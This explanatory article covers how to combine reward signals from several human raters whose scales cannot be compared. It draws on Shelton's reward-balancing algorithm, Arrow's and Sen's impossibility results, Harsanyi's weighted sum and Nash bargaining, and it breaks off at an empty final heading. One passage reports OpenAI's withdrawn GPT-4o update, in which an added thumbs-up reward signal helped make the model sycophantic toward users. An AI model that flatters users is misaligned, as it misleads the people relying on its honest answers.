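# Combining feedback from several human raters whose reward scales cannot be compared

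## Why adding up several people's rewards goes wrong

In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores of its behaviour. The score it receives at one step is the *reward*. The agent tries to increase its *return*, the long-run sum or average of its rewards, by learning a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the textbook form of the return as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

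Many real agents have several streams of rewards, rather than the single stream of the textbook agent. A lift controller, for example, has to trade the number of passengers it carries per minute against their average wait. Chat models learn from many people's judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use the judgements to fit a *reward model*, a function that predicts the score people would give an answer, and then train the chat model to score highly on it. A *source* is anything that supplies its own reward signal, whether a goal, a software module or a person. Sources who are people are usually called *raters*.

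The easy way to get a standard reinforcement learning problem with a single reward is to add the sources' rewards at every step and train the agent on the total. Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that this can discard vital information and lead the agent to a wrong solution. When the sources are people, their rewards may also have no common unit.

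### The residents and their dials

Shelton's example is a home entertainment system that senses which residents are in the room and picks a television programme for them. Its designer might set the reward to the number of people paying attention. A reward of 2 then leaves out which two people are watching, although the designer knows who is in the room and could have kept that information. This reward at least uses the same unit for everybody, because it counts people.

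Suppose each resident rewards the system by turning a dial, and one habitually turns it twice as far as another. If the system adds the readings, that resident's likes and dislikes count double. Shelton holds that using bigger numbers should not give a resident twice the control over the television. A reading of 8 reflects both how much the resident likes the programme and how that resident uses the dial, and the system has no separate measurement of either.

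A single resident's rewards can still be compared with each other. If resident s gets a higher return under one policy than under another, s prefers the first policy. But these rewards give us no way to weigh that preference against another resident's.

### What survives a change of scale

Suppose two residents, A and B, score three programmes, X, Y and Z. A scores them 100, 0 and 60, and B scores them 0, 1 and 0.9. The raw sums are 100 for X, 1 for Y and 60.9 for Z, so X wins. X is A's favourite but B's last choice. A finds Z decent and B likes it nearly as much as Y, yet it loses by a wide margin.

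Multiplying B's scores by 1,000 doesn't change B's preferences, but it changes the sums to 100 for X, 1,000 for Y and 960 for Z, so Y now wins even though A likes it least. Any of the three can win depending only on the unit used for B's scores. X wins if the multiplier is below about 44, Z wins if it is between about 44 and 600, and Y wins if it is above 600.

Multiplication is the mildest change that matters here. An *affine* transform multiplies by a positive number and adds a constant. A *monotonic* transform is any change that keeps the order, even if it stretches some gaps and shrinks others. The table shows each applied to B's scores, with A's left unchanged.

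| Change to B's scores | B's scores for X, Y, Z | What remains of the original information | Raw sums for X, Y, Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 0.9 | Everything | 100, 1, 60.9 | X |
| Multiply by 50 | 0, 50, 45 | Order, relative size of gaps, position of zero | 100, 50, 105 | Z |
| Multiply by 50 and add 5 (affine) | 5, 55, 50 | Order, relative size of gaps | 105, 55, 110 | Z |
| Keep only the order (monotonic) | 0, 50, 5 | Order | 100, 50, 65 | X |

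B's original scores put Z nine times as far from X as from Y. The affine change preserves that ratio (45 to 5), but the monotonic one inverts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* applies the same test to statements about people's welfare. A statement is meaningful if it stays true under every change of scale considered harmless. If all monotonic changes are harmless, "B prefers Z to X" is meaningful, but "B prefers Z to X by a lot" is not. We can then say only that Z is both residents' second choice, not that it suits them both.

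A method of combining scores has *invariance* to a kind of change if making that change to one source's numbers leaves the collective outcome the same. Shelton set a demanding standard for this. The resident who doubles every reward is the simplest case, but the problem he describes also includes "any other monotonic transforms of the returns".

A monotonic change to the return keeps a rater's ranking of policies by definition, but the same change applied to the reward at each step may not. Suppose a rater gives one policy rewards of 2 and 2, and another policy rewards of 3 and 0. Without discounting, the totals are 4 and 3. Squaring every reward keeps the order of the individual rewards, but the totals become 8 and 9, so the preferred policy changes even with a single rater. Affine changes are safer. If the return is an average over time, as in Shelton's set-up, multiplying each reward by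 a positive number and adding a constant changes the return in the same way. Skalse and colleagues also distinguish positive scaling from the wider class of order-preserving changes to rewards.

### Three routes to outsized control

In the dial story, B gets more influence over the sum by using large numbers. B could do this without bad intent, perhaps from having grown up with marks out of 1,000.

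A rater can also gain control by submitting more feedback. Suppose B keeps the small scale but enters the same honest scores repeatedly, while A enters them once. After 45 entries the totals favour Z, and after 601 they favour Y, just as if B had multiplied the scores. Averaging each person's entries before combining them prevents this, but it doesn't stop B from multiplying the scores. Similarly, if a reward model gives every label in its pooled training data equal weight, a person who supplies 600 labels has 600 times the weight of a person who supplies one, whether or not anybody chose that. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that a model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

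Raters may also exaggerate deliberately. Shelton expected that residents who know they are training the system will try all kinds of reward strategies to steer it. B, whose honest scores are 0, 1 and 0.9, can report 0, 1,000 and 900, and an engineer can't tell from those scores alone whether B is exaggerating or honestly uses a large scale. An honest rater's scale is a habit, so the engineer can estimate it from past scores and divide it out, but a tactical rater adapts to the correction. If the system allows no score above 1, B can still report 0 instead of 0.9 for Z, in the hope of making Y look like the only acceptable programme. Fixing the range of scores therefore corrects for habits but only partly for tactics, which is why the *Survey* counts incentives for truthful feedback as part of the aggregation problem.

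### Error and disagreement

So far we have assumed that A and B want different programmes. Much of the work on combining scores starts instead from the case where raters are all measuring the same thing badly.

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, consider reviewers of conference papers. Each paper i has a true value xᵢ, and reviewer j reports fⱼ(xᵢ), where fⱼ is unknown but always increases with the true value. A lenient reviewer may score every paper between 0.6 and 1, while a strict one scores them all between 0 and 0.4. A moderate reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 may correspond to an extreme reviewer's 0.1 and 0.9. Simpler models let reviewers differ only by a shift (lenient or strict), or by a shift and a multiplier.

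In the basic, noise-free version of this model, two reviewers who read the same papers always rank them the same way. A and B rank X, Y and Z in opposite orders, so no pair of increasing functions could produce both rankings from one set of true values. Either at least one reviewer misjudged the papers, or there is no single true value for each paper.

The remedy depends on whether the raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different tastes. If X, Y and Z are papers, more reviewers help because independent mistakes tend to cancel, and it makes sense to correct for leniency and to trust accurate reviewers more. If they are television programmes, there are no mistakes to cancel, because a taste for football can't be accurate or inaccurate. Polling a thousand more residents would make the average steadier, but it would still combine private scales that can't be compared.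 The household needs a rule for sharing control of the television, and choosing one is partly an ethical decision.

Raban (2024), in *How should we aggregate ratings?*, accepts the plain average when ratings are noisy readings of one quality score, but rejects it when raters use personal scales. In his example, two users of a film site both give a film 9. The first usually rates between 3 and 7, so a 9 is high praise. The second gives 9 to half of all films and 10 to the rest, so this film is in the bottom half. The problem is worse when raters see different items. According to *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021), which deals with a student paper competition, when judges score different papers, their personal scales affect the average scores even if they all agree on the order, and very low or very high scores tend to dominate a paper's total.

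Raban's own model falls between the two situations, because it allows users to rank films differently but treats the population's consensus as the quality to estimate. That seems reasonable for a film site, but in a household of two it would treat B's tastes as a deviation from a consensus that does not exist.

In feedback on language models, the two are hard to tell apart, and developers have often assumed that disagreement is error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or slips, and "signal" if annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in human-labelled preference data into ten categories. They traced most disagreements to factors such as underspecified tasks or response style,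 and found that standard reward models fail to account for them. Underspecified tasks are a third kind of case, because two annotators who read a vague request differently may want the same thing. A clearer request would resolve their disagreement without averaging or sharing control.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that reward models learn to predict the majority label, so their single score doesn't show whether annotators disagreed. It adds that some annotators' responses may not express a real preference. If so, those responses are noise, and a better method of combining them would not fix that.

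### When a plain sum is defensible

A designer who writes all the reward signals can also decide how much each is worth relative to the others. The designer of the lift controller can decide how many seconds of waiting one more passenger per minute is worth, and then add the two rewards. Shelton's reservation about this case is practical, because the designer may later want different weights, and an agent that knows only the total would have to relearn from scratch.

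A reward signal's actual influence on training can still differ from its assigned weight. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, then withdrew it within days. The update was trained on several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was the company's early assessment, and it named other changes as possible contributors.

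Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured such a gap between stated and actual weights in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. A language model scores an answer on each of K criteria, and the reward is the average of those scores. A criterion's gain is its mean score for answers that satisfy it minus its mean score for answers that do not. Every criterion has the same weight, 1/K, but satisfying one with gain Δ adds Δ/K to the reward on average, so the criteria that the model scores more decisively count for more. For one judge model on one dataset, the gains averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

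Fan and colleagues used the true labels to give every criterion an equal gain, rescaling each so that failing answers averaged 0 and satisfactory ones 1. This improved the result in only one of six comparisons across three kinds of score. The share of answer groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26% on that dataset and from 14.87% to 12.39% on another, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random error in that criterion. So when scores come from one judge and one set of criteria, a raw sum with unequal weights can work better than a rescaled one. But these tests had a correct ranking to recover, and there is no such ranking for two residents with opposite tastes.

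Adding up separate people's rewards requires a real common unit but not a common zero. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) allows each person's number u to be replaced by aᵢ + bu, where b must be the same positive number for everybody but the constant aᵢ may differ from person to person. For example, adding 500 to all of A's scores changes the sums to 600, 501 and 560.9 but keeps them in the same order.

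In reinforcement learning, A's extra 500 is harmless only while A scores every option. Shelton's set-up counts an absent source as zero. A system that adds up dial readings and has some influence over who stays in the room would therefore earn the extra 500 at every step by keeping A there, whatever is on.

If the dials recorded minutes of waiting saved, both residents' readings would be in the same unit and their sum would be meaningful, though it would still ignore how the minutes were divided between them. Enjoyment of a television programme has no such unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparisons between people are harder to justify if welfare is a feeling, accessible only to the person who has it, than if it consists of objective goods.

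## What economics had shown about comparing people's utilities (1950–1980)

Economists argued about whether people's utilities can be compared long before anyone trained an agent on several people's rewards. A person's *utility* is a number for how good an option is for them. In 1935 Lionel Robbins declared comparisons of utility between people meaningless, and Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, found welfare economics still influenced by that idea. Kenneth Arrow agreed with Robbins, writing in 1951 that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another (*Arrow's Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014). He therefore asked what a group can decide from its members' rankings alone.

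### Arrow's theorem

In Arrow's set-up each person ranks the options, perhaps with ties, and a rule turns these rankings into one collective ranking. Resident A would submit X, Z, Y and resident B would submit Y, Z, X. Arrow wanted the rule to meet five conditions, which in their modern form are:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
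- *Weak Pareto*: if everybody strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five if there are at least two people and at least three options. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. If three people rank the programmes XYZ, YZX and ZXY, two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

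Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, shows that if everybody ranks Z either first or last, the collective ranking must also put Z at the top or the bottom. If it didn't, it would place Z between two others, say X at least as high as Z and Z at least as high as Y. Now suppose everybody moves Y above X. Nobody's comparison of Z with X or Y changes, because Z stays first or last on each person's list, so by independence the collective ranking still has Z between them, with X at least as high as Y. But everybody now prefers Y to X, which contradicts weak Pareto.

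Next, suppose everybody ranks Z last and then, one at a time, moves it to first place. Z begins at the bottom of the collective ranking and finishes at the top, so it must jump when some person, the pivot, moves it. Now suppose the pivot ranks X above Z and Z above Y, while those who moved Z earlier keep it first and the rest keep it last. Everybody compares X with Z as they did before the jump, so X is collectively above Z. Everybody compares Z with Y as they did after the jump, so Z is collectively above Y. X is therefore collectively above Y, however everyone else ranks X and Y. Repeating the argument with another option in Z's place shows that the pivot also decides the pairs that include Z, and so is a dictator.

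The proof uses independence at nearly every step, and critics attack this condition more than any other. Arrow defended it partly by arguing that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. Gerry Mackie replied that the condition also excludes options that are relevant in the ordinary sense. In the 2000 American presidential election, for instance, it requires that the collective ranking of Bush and Gore not depend on how voters ranked Nader, who was on the same ballot. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) traces the condition to an unreflective use of logical positivism, the doctrine that a meaningful claim must be open to observation. He argues that the same thinking led economists to treat Arrow's theorem as a disturbing paradox and abandon a productive field.

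### Why better numbers don't help on their own

Rankings leave out how much a person prefers one option to another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown how to recover some of this information from choices between lotteries. If A scores X, Y and Z at 100, 0 and 60, A should be indifferent between watching Z for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of Y. If B scores them at 0, 1 and 0.9, B should be indifferent between Z and a lottery with a 10% chance of X and a 90% chance of Y. Utilities of this kind are *cardinal*. They fix the relative sizes of the gaps between one person's options, but a positive affine transform leaves their meaning unchanged.

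Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework in 1970 so that people could submit utilities instead of rankings. He found that cardinal utilities don't remove the impossibility if nobody can compare them between people. The reason is surprisingly simple, and Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, prove it in a few lines. Under independence, a rule that compares two options may look at only two numbers from each person. Take any two unequal numbers u and v, and let an increasing function Φ change them to Φ(u) and Φ(v). An affine transform with multiplier a and constant b does exactly the same if

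a = (Φ(v) − Φ(u)) / (v − u) and b = Φ(u) − au.

The monotonic change that turned B's scores for X, Y and Z from 0, 1 and 0.9 into 0, 50 and 5 is not affine, because no single multiplier and constant produce all three new scores. But multiplying by 50 gives the new scores for X and Y, and multiplying by about 5.6 gives those for X and Z. A rule that uses only one pair of options at a time and is unaffected by affine changes must therefore be unaffected by every monotonic change too. The size of a gap between a person's scores is informative only when compared with another of that person's gaps, which requires a third option. Researchers later proved a version of the impossibility for agents built from software modules.

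### Which comparisons permit which rules

Sen's framework also lets theorists start by assuming which comparisons between people make sense, then find the rules that use only those comparisons. Kevin Roberts proved several of the main results in two 1980 papers, and the table draws on his later review and on Blackorby and Bossert's survey. Each row assumes unrestricted domain, a collective ranking, independence, respect for unanimous preferences and equal treatment of everyone.

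| Comparisons that make sense | Harmless changes to the scores | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own order | A separate increasing function for each person | None (a dictatorship, if people need not count equally) |
| Each person's own order and gaps | A separate multiplier and constant for each person | None (a dictatorship, if people need not count equally) |
| Levels between people: "A is better off than B" | One increasing function for everybody | The score at a fixed position, such as the worst-off person's |
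| Gaps between people: "A gains more than B loses" | One multiplier for everybody, separate constants | The sum |
| Levels and gaps between people | One multiplier and one constant for everybody | The sum, or priority to the worst off |
| Levels and gaps between people, and a meaningful zero | One multiplier for everybody | Sums of powers of the scores, with a separate weight for negative scores |

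The rows for levels alone and for a meaningful zero also assume that small changes in scores never change the collective ranking abruptly. The two rows that combine levels and gaps assume that there are at least three people and that anyone equally well off under two options has no influence on the choice between them. When only levels and gaps are meaningful, theorists also exclude rules with an extreme preference for inequality.

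Shelton's standard requires invariance to any monotonic transform of one source's returns, so a method that meets it can use only the information in the top row. If such a method ranks policies collectively, we should therefore expect it to break one of Arrow's other conditions.

If a designer assumes that raters' scores are comparable when they aren't, the worst-off rule's choice can depend on where a rater's scale starts. On the raw scores, the rule selects Z, whose lower score is 0.9, compared with 0 for X and Y. If B adds 200 to every score, A's score is always the lower one, so only A's scores affect the result and the rule selects X, B's last choice.

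A collective ranking can be based on verbal grades instead of numbers. Suppose people grade each option as excellent, good, poor or terrible, and the options are ranked by their median grade. With an odd number of people, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed the idea starting in 2007, insist that everybody must share a common language of grades. If people may have very different thresholds for "good", the grades contain no more information than rankings do, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies. Giving raters labelled stars instead of a dial therefore helps only if they use the labels in the same way.

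Comparisons of gaps are also of limited use. If A gains more from a change than either B or a third resident, C, loses, we still don't know whether A gains more than B and C lose together. Roberts proved that if a rule may use only the order of these gains and losses, and may look only at the two options in question, it can do no better than add up the utilities of two chosen people and ignore everybody else. The usual theorem in favour of the sum avoids this limit because it uses other options to build the utility scale.

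### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave the best-known argument for adding utilities. He assumed that each person's preferences between lotteries fit the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and that the collective preferences do too. He also assumed that if everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the collective. It follows that collective utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. For the two residents, leaving out an irrelevant constant, it is

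W = w_A u_A + w_B u_B.

This formula can be derived without comparing A with B, so it leaves the weights open. If B doubles every score, halving w_B gives the same W. A weight of 100 on B's scores could mean that B matters a great deal or that B uses small numbers, and A's and B's choices between lotteries cannot show which. The theorem supports using a weighted sum but excludes none of the household's three programmes, because each wins at some weight. Harsanyi thought that the weights could have an objective basis if enough were known about the individuals, and that otherwise they would depend on value judgments.

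The theorem does restrict how the collective treats chance. At a weight of 100, X and Y both score 100, so a coin toss between them also scores 100. The collective must therefore be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving A the favourite programme, even though the coin gives B a chance. Critics have also asked whether lottery utilities measure well-being at all. B might accept Z in place of a 90% chance of Y because B dislikes gambling, not because Z is nearly as enjoyable as Y.

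### Nash's product and the fallback point

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, avoided weights by multiplying. He considered two people who can cooperate in several ways, and measured each person's utility from what that person would get without cooperation, so that this *fallback point* counts as zero for both. His solution is the bargain that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

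(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where d_A and d_B are the utilities at the fallback. If B multiplies every score by 1,000, every product also grows by a factor of 1,000, so the same bargain stays on top. In a sum, the same change would enlarge B's part alone.

Nash's example is a barter between Bill, who has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the best bargain, Bill keeps the box and hands over the rest, while Jack keeps the hat and hands over the rest. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him for goods worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, a gain of 5. The product of the two gains is 60. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by 10 makes his gain 50 and the product 600, but the best bargain is the same.

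Nash derived the product from a few assumptions. The solution must not leave both people able to do better. If the situation looks the same from both sides, they must gain equally. Removing bargains they didn't choose must not change the solution. To see why these assumptions lead to the product, choose each person's unit so that the bargain with the largest product gives both a gain of 1. No available bargain can then have gains that sum to more than 2, because some lottery between it and the (1, 1) bargain would have a product above 1. All the available bargains therefore fit inside a symmetrical square in which (1, 1) is the best equal outcome. The first two assumptions select (1, 1) from the square, and by the third, it remains the solution when the unavailable bargains are removed.

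The fallback is needed because adding a constant to one rater's scores can change which option has the highest product. If B adds 5 to every raw score and the system still treats zero as the fallback, the products for X, Y and Z are 500, 0 and 354. X wins, although B's preferences haven't changed. Subtracting B's true fallback score removes the added 5.

The choice of fallback also affects who gets what. On a scale from 0 to 1, A's scores for X, Y and Z are 1, 0 and 0.6. If the fallback is each resident's worst programme, maximising the product selects Z. The result changes if the television stays off unless they agree, and A values an evening without it at 0.5 while B values it at 0. A then gains only 0.1 from Z, and the best bargain is a lottery with a 62.5% chance of Z and a 37.5% chance of X. A gets X more often because A has less to lose from disagreement. This may predict well how two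 people would bargain, but it isn't obviously a fair way to choose a programme.

Nash's rule avoids Sen's impossibility because whether it ranks X above Z depends on a third outcome, the fallback, which violates Arrow's independence condition. That condition differs from Nash's similar-sounding assumption about unavailable bargains, which concerns removing options while everyone's utilities stay fixed.

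### Rankings, honesty and chance

The *Borda count* uses only rankings and violates independence. It gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it, then adds up the points from all voters. Roberts interprets it as a utilitarian's best guess at which option has the largest total utility. A utilitarian who has only rankings has no reason to think that one step in a ranking is larger than another, and so counts every step as equal.

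Voters can exploit this, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. One voter ranks four candidates P, Q, R, S, and two others rank them Q, P, R, S. Q wins with 8 points to P's 7. If the first voter falsely puts Q last, Q drops to 6 and P wins. When faced with this objection, Borda is said to have replied indignantly that his scheme was for honest people.

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no rater can gain by misreporting a preference. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, a rule that always names one winner is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship.

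One way out is to restrict the rankings people can have. Suppose three residents must agree on a volume, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite. Choosing the median favourite is then strategy-proof, because a resident who wants more volume than the median can't raise it by asking for still more. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters the median favourite also wins every majority vote against another setting. Television programmes can seldom be ordered along a single line like this. With two residents there is no middle favourite, so the designer has to add a fixed "phantom" vote, which becomes the chosen volume whenever it lies between their favourites.

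Randomization offers another, limited solution. In 1977 Gibbard considered rules that turn rankings into a lottery over the options. He required that nobody can raise their expected utility by misreporting, and that an option everybody ranks first wins for certain. With three or more options, only *random dictatorships* meet both requirements. These rules draw one rater, with probabilities fixed in advance, and select that rater's first choice. Raters have no reason to misreport, because a report matters only if its rater is drawn, and that rater then gets the option they ranked first. Since the rule uses only first choices, the scale of each rater's rewards doesn't affect the result.

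In the household example, rules that use only rankings give the same result whether B scores Z at 0.9, as before, or at 0.3, because B's order stays the same. The table compares these rules with the Nash product in both cases. The product uses scores from 0 to 1 and takes each resident's worst programme as the fallback.

| Rule | B scores Z at 0.9 | B scores Z at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | X, Y and Z tie at 2 points each | X, Y and Z tie at 2 points each |
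| Random dictatorship, equal chances | X or Y at even odds | X or Y at even odds |
| Nash product | Z, with 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | An even lottery over X and Y, with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, against 0.18 for Z |

When B scores Z at 0.9, both residents prefer Z to the lottery that random dictatorship gives them. The lottery is worth 0.5 to each of them, while Z is worth 0.6 to A and 0.9 to B. Random dictatorship can never choose Z, because Z is nobody's first choice. When B scores Z at 0.3, B prefers the lottery. A rule that uses only the residents' rankings of the three programmes can't distinguish these cases. It could if B also ranked the lottery, because B would put it below Z in the first case and above Z in the second. Rankings of lotteries therefore contain much of the information that rankings of programmes leave out, but they still give no common unit for A and B.

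### The case for comparing people anyway

Many economists and philosophers reject the premise that comparisons of utility between people are meaningless. In Sen's example, few of us would hesitate to say that the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. We can make this judgment without knowing exactly how to convert Nero's utility into another Roman's, because it holds for any remotely plausible conversion rate.

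Sen built a theory of *partial comparability* on this idea. It uses a range of exchange rates instead of a single one, and ranks one option above another only if it has the larger sum of utilities at every rate in the range. Suppose we judge that the gap between B's best and worst programmes matters at least half as much as A's gap, and at most twice as much. If B's score for Z is 0.9, Z has the largest sum at every rate in the range, so this rough comparison is enough to choose it. If B's score is 0.3, X wins when B's gap counts for less than A's and Y wins when it counts for more, so Sen's method leaves X and Y unranked. Roberts describes a bolder alternative: estimate the expected sum from whatever information is available and accept some guesswork. Relative utilitarianism, a later proposal, counts the two gaps as equal.

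Ng defends fuller comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If A can notice thirty steps of improvement between the worst programme and the best, and B can notice only ten, the steps could serve as a common unit. This assumes that one noticeable step matters equally whoever has it, which is an ethical claim. It also requires counting the steps, which a household dial doesn't do.

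People who accept that comparing utilities makes sense may still disagree about the comparisons. Person A may think that A's pleasure in X outweighs B's pleasure in Y, while B thinks the reverse. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, studied how to combine several people's comparisons into one. Under mild conditions, if the comparisons cover only levels and gaps, the only possible method is to adopt one person's comparisons and ignore everyone else's. If they also cover ratios, such as "twice as well off", a weighted product becomes possible.

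## Votes with a limited budget: Shelton's algorithm (2000)

Shelton, then at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided control over the agent's behaviour equally among the sources instead of trying to compare different people's utilities. Control has a common unit because the probabilities of the agent's possible actions always add up to 1. A designer can therefore divide it into equal shares whatever reward scales the sources use. The algorithm gives each source one share, in the form of *votes*, and uses that source's rewards to work out how to cast them.

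### Votes and effort

At each step the agent observes a situation x, such as which residents are in the room, and takes an action a with probability π(x, a). The agent has no memory, so this probability depends only on what it observes at that moment. The policy is a weighted average of votes:

π(x, a) = Σₛ αₛ(x) vₛ(x, a) / Σₛ αₛ(x)

Here vₛ(x, a) is source s's vote for action a in situation x. A source's votes in each situation must be nonnegative and add up to 1. The weight αₛ(x) is the source's *effort* in that situation. Efforts must also be nonnegative, and each source's efforts must add up to 1 across all situations, so more effort in one situation leaves less for the others. Both sums in the formula cover only the sources present at the time.

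Suppose A and B watch television in the mornings and the evenings, and can choose only between programmes X and Y. A always wants X and B always wants Y. Evenings matter four times as much as mornings to A, and the reverse is true for B. If both split their efforts evenly, X is on half the time. The algorithm looks for a solution in which A puts two-thirds of the effort into evenings and B puts two-thirds into mornings, so X is on for two-thirds of the evenings and one-third of the mornings. Both prefer this to an even split. The exchange relies only on each person's own comparison of mornings with evenings.

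### Why the agent can't simply learn the votes

Shelton gives a small example of how an agent fails when it learns the votes directly, by adjusting each source's votes until that source's return stops rising. In a single situation with two actions, the first source wants only action 1, and the second wants an equal mix of both. The agent learns a vote of (1, 0) for the first source. The second source can then reward the agent until its own vote becomes (0, 1), because the two votes then average to the (0.5, 0.5) it prefers.

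In Shelton's view, whether this is the right policy for the pair depends on how the designer defines the problem. But if the first source leaves, the only vote left is (0, 1), and the agent always takes action 2, which the second source never wanted. Its vote served to offset the first source's, so it doesn't describe the second source's own preferences. The vote is therefore of no use once the set of sources changes, which happens all the time in a household where people walk in and out of the room.

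Shelton therefore has the agent learn each source's preferences, which don't depend on which other sources are present, and recompute the votes from these preferences whenever a source arrives or leaves. He treats the voting as a game in which the sources are the players, the votes are their moves, and each player's payoff is its own return. The algorithm looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of votes from which no source can raise its return by changing only its own votes. (This is different from Nash's bargaining product.) The sources only supply rewards, and the agent works out the votes for them.

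### Estimating what each source prefers

To compute an equilibrium, the agent needs to predict each source's return under policies that it hasn't tried. Shelton assumes that each source has an ideal policy and that its return falls as the agent's policy moves away from this ideal. Let pₛ(x, a) be the ideal probability of action a in situation x, and let βₛ(x) be the importance of situation x to the source, with the importances adding up to 1. The estimated return is

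R̂ₛ = bₛ − kₛ Σₓ βₛ(x) Dₛ(x), where Dₛ(x) = Σₐ pₛ(x, a) log [pₛ(x, a) / π(x, a)].

Dₛ(x) is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the policy matches the ideal and positive otherwise. Suppose there are two actions and the ideal probability of the first is 0.6. A policy that gives the first action a probability of 0.5 has a divergence of about 0.02, and one that gives it 0.9 has a divergence of about 0.31. The nonnegative constant kₛ accounts for the scale of the source's rewards, and bₛ accounts for a shift up or down.

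The formula is convenient to fit because, apart from a constant, it is a sum of terms kₛβₛ(x)pₛ(x, a) × log π(x, a), one for each action in each situation. The agent follows a policy for a while and records its action probabilities and the average reward from each source. After several such runs, it fits the coefficients kₛβₛ(x)pₛ(x, a) by least squares, without letting any of them go negative. A source's coefficients add up to kₛ. Situation x's share of that sum is βₛ(x), and action a's share of that situation's coefficients is pₛ(x, a).

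This form allows for only one ideal policy, and Shelton thought a better estimator would improve the algorithm more than any other change. He gives the example of a delivery agent that can store one bit of memory. It could set the bit to 1 when it picks up cargo and to 0 when it delivers, or the other way round. Both codes work equally well, but a policy halfway between them doesn't work, and a formula with a single peak can't represent both solutions.

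Shelton's doctoral thesis, *Importance Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Objectives* (2001), took a different approach to the estimates. He reused recorded runs, giving more weight to those that the policy being evaluated would have been more likely to produce. This requires no knowledge of the environment and gives an estimated return for every policy. He proposed using these estimates to balance several objectives as circumstances change.

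### From preferences to votes

The algorithm next finds each source's *best response*, the votes and efforts that maximise its estimated return while everybody else's stay fixed. If the efforts are fixed too, and we ignore for a moment that votes can't be negative, the best votes are

vₛ(x, a) = pₛ(x, a) + Σₜ αₜ(x) [pₛ(x, a) − vₜ(x, a)] / αₛ(x),

where t runs over the other sources present. The formula starts from the source's ideal and adds a correction for how far the others' votes depart from it. If the correction fits within the source's budget, the policy in that situation becomes exactly the source's ideal. If some votes come out negative, the algorithm sets them to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

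With three or more actions, this rescaling gives only an approximate best response. Suppose two sources have equal effort, and the first has an ideal of (0.5, 0.5, 0) while the second votes (0, 0.2, 0.8). The algorithm gives the first source a vote of about (0.56, 0.44, 0), but the source would do slightly better with (0.6, 0.4, 0) because that vote would make the first two actions equally likely.

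Shelton found no comparable formula for the efforts, so the algorithm improves them in small steps, moving effort to wherever it raises the estimated return most. Differentiating the estimate shows that the benefit of a little more effort in situation x is proportional to

[βₛ(x) / α(x)] × [Σₐ pₛ(x, a) vₛ(x, a) / π(x, a) − 1],

where α(x) is the total effort that all sources spend there. The second bracket is zero if the policy already matches the source's ideal, so a source gains nothing by spending effort where it has already got its way. The first is large if the situation is important to the source and few others are spending effort on it. The algorithm alternates between votes and efforts until both settle, which usually takes a few tens of steps.

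To find the equilibrium, the algorithm first sets every source's votes to its ideal probabilities and its efforts to its importances. In each round, it then computes every source's best response and replaces all the votes and efforts at once. If the changes grow from one round to the next, it moves only halfway to the new values to keep the votes from swinging back and forth. Shelton does not prove that this always ends in an equilibrium, but it settled consistently in his simulations.

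### Three sources and one choice

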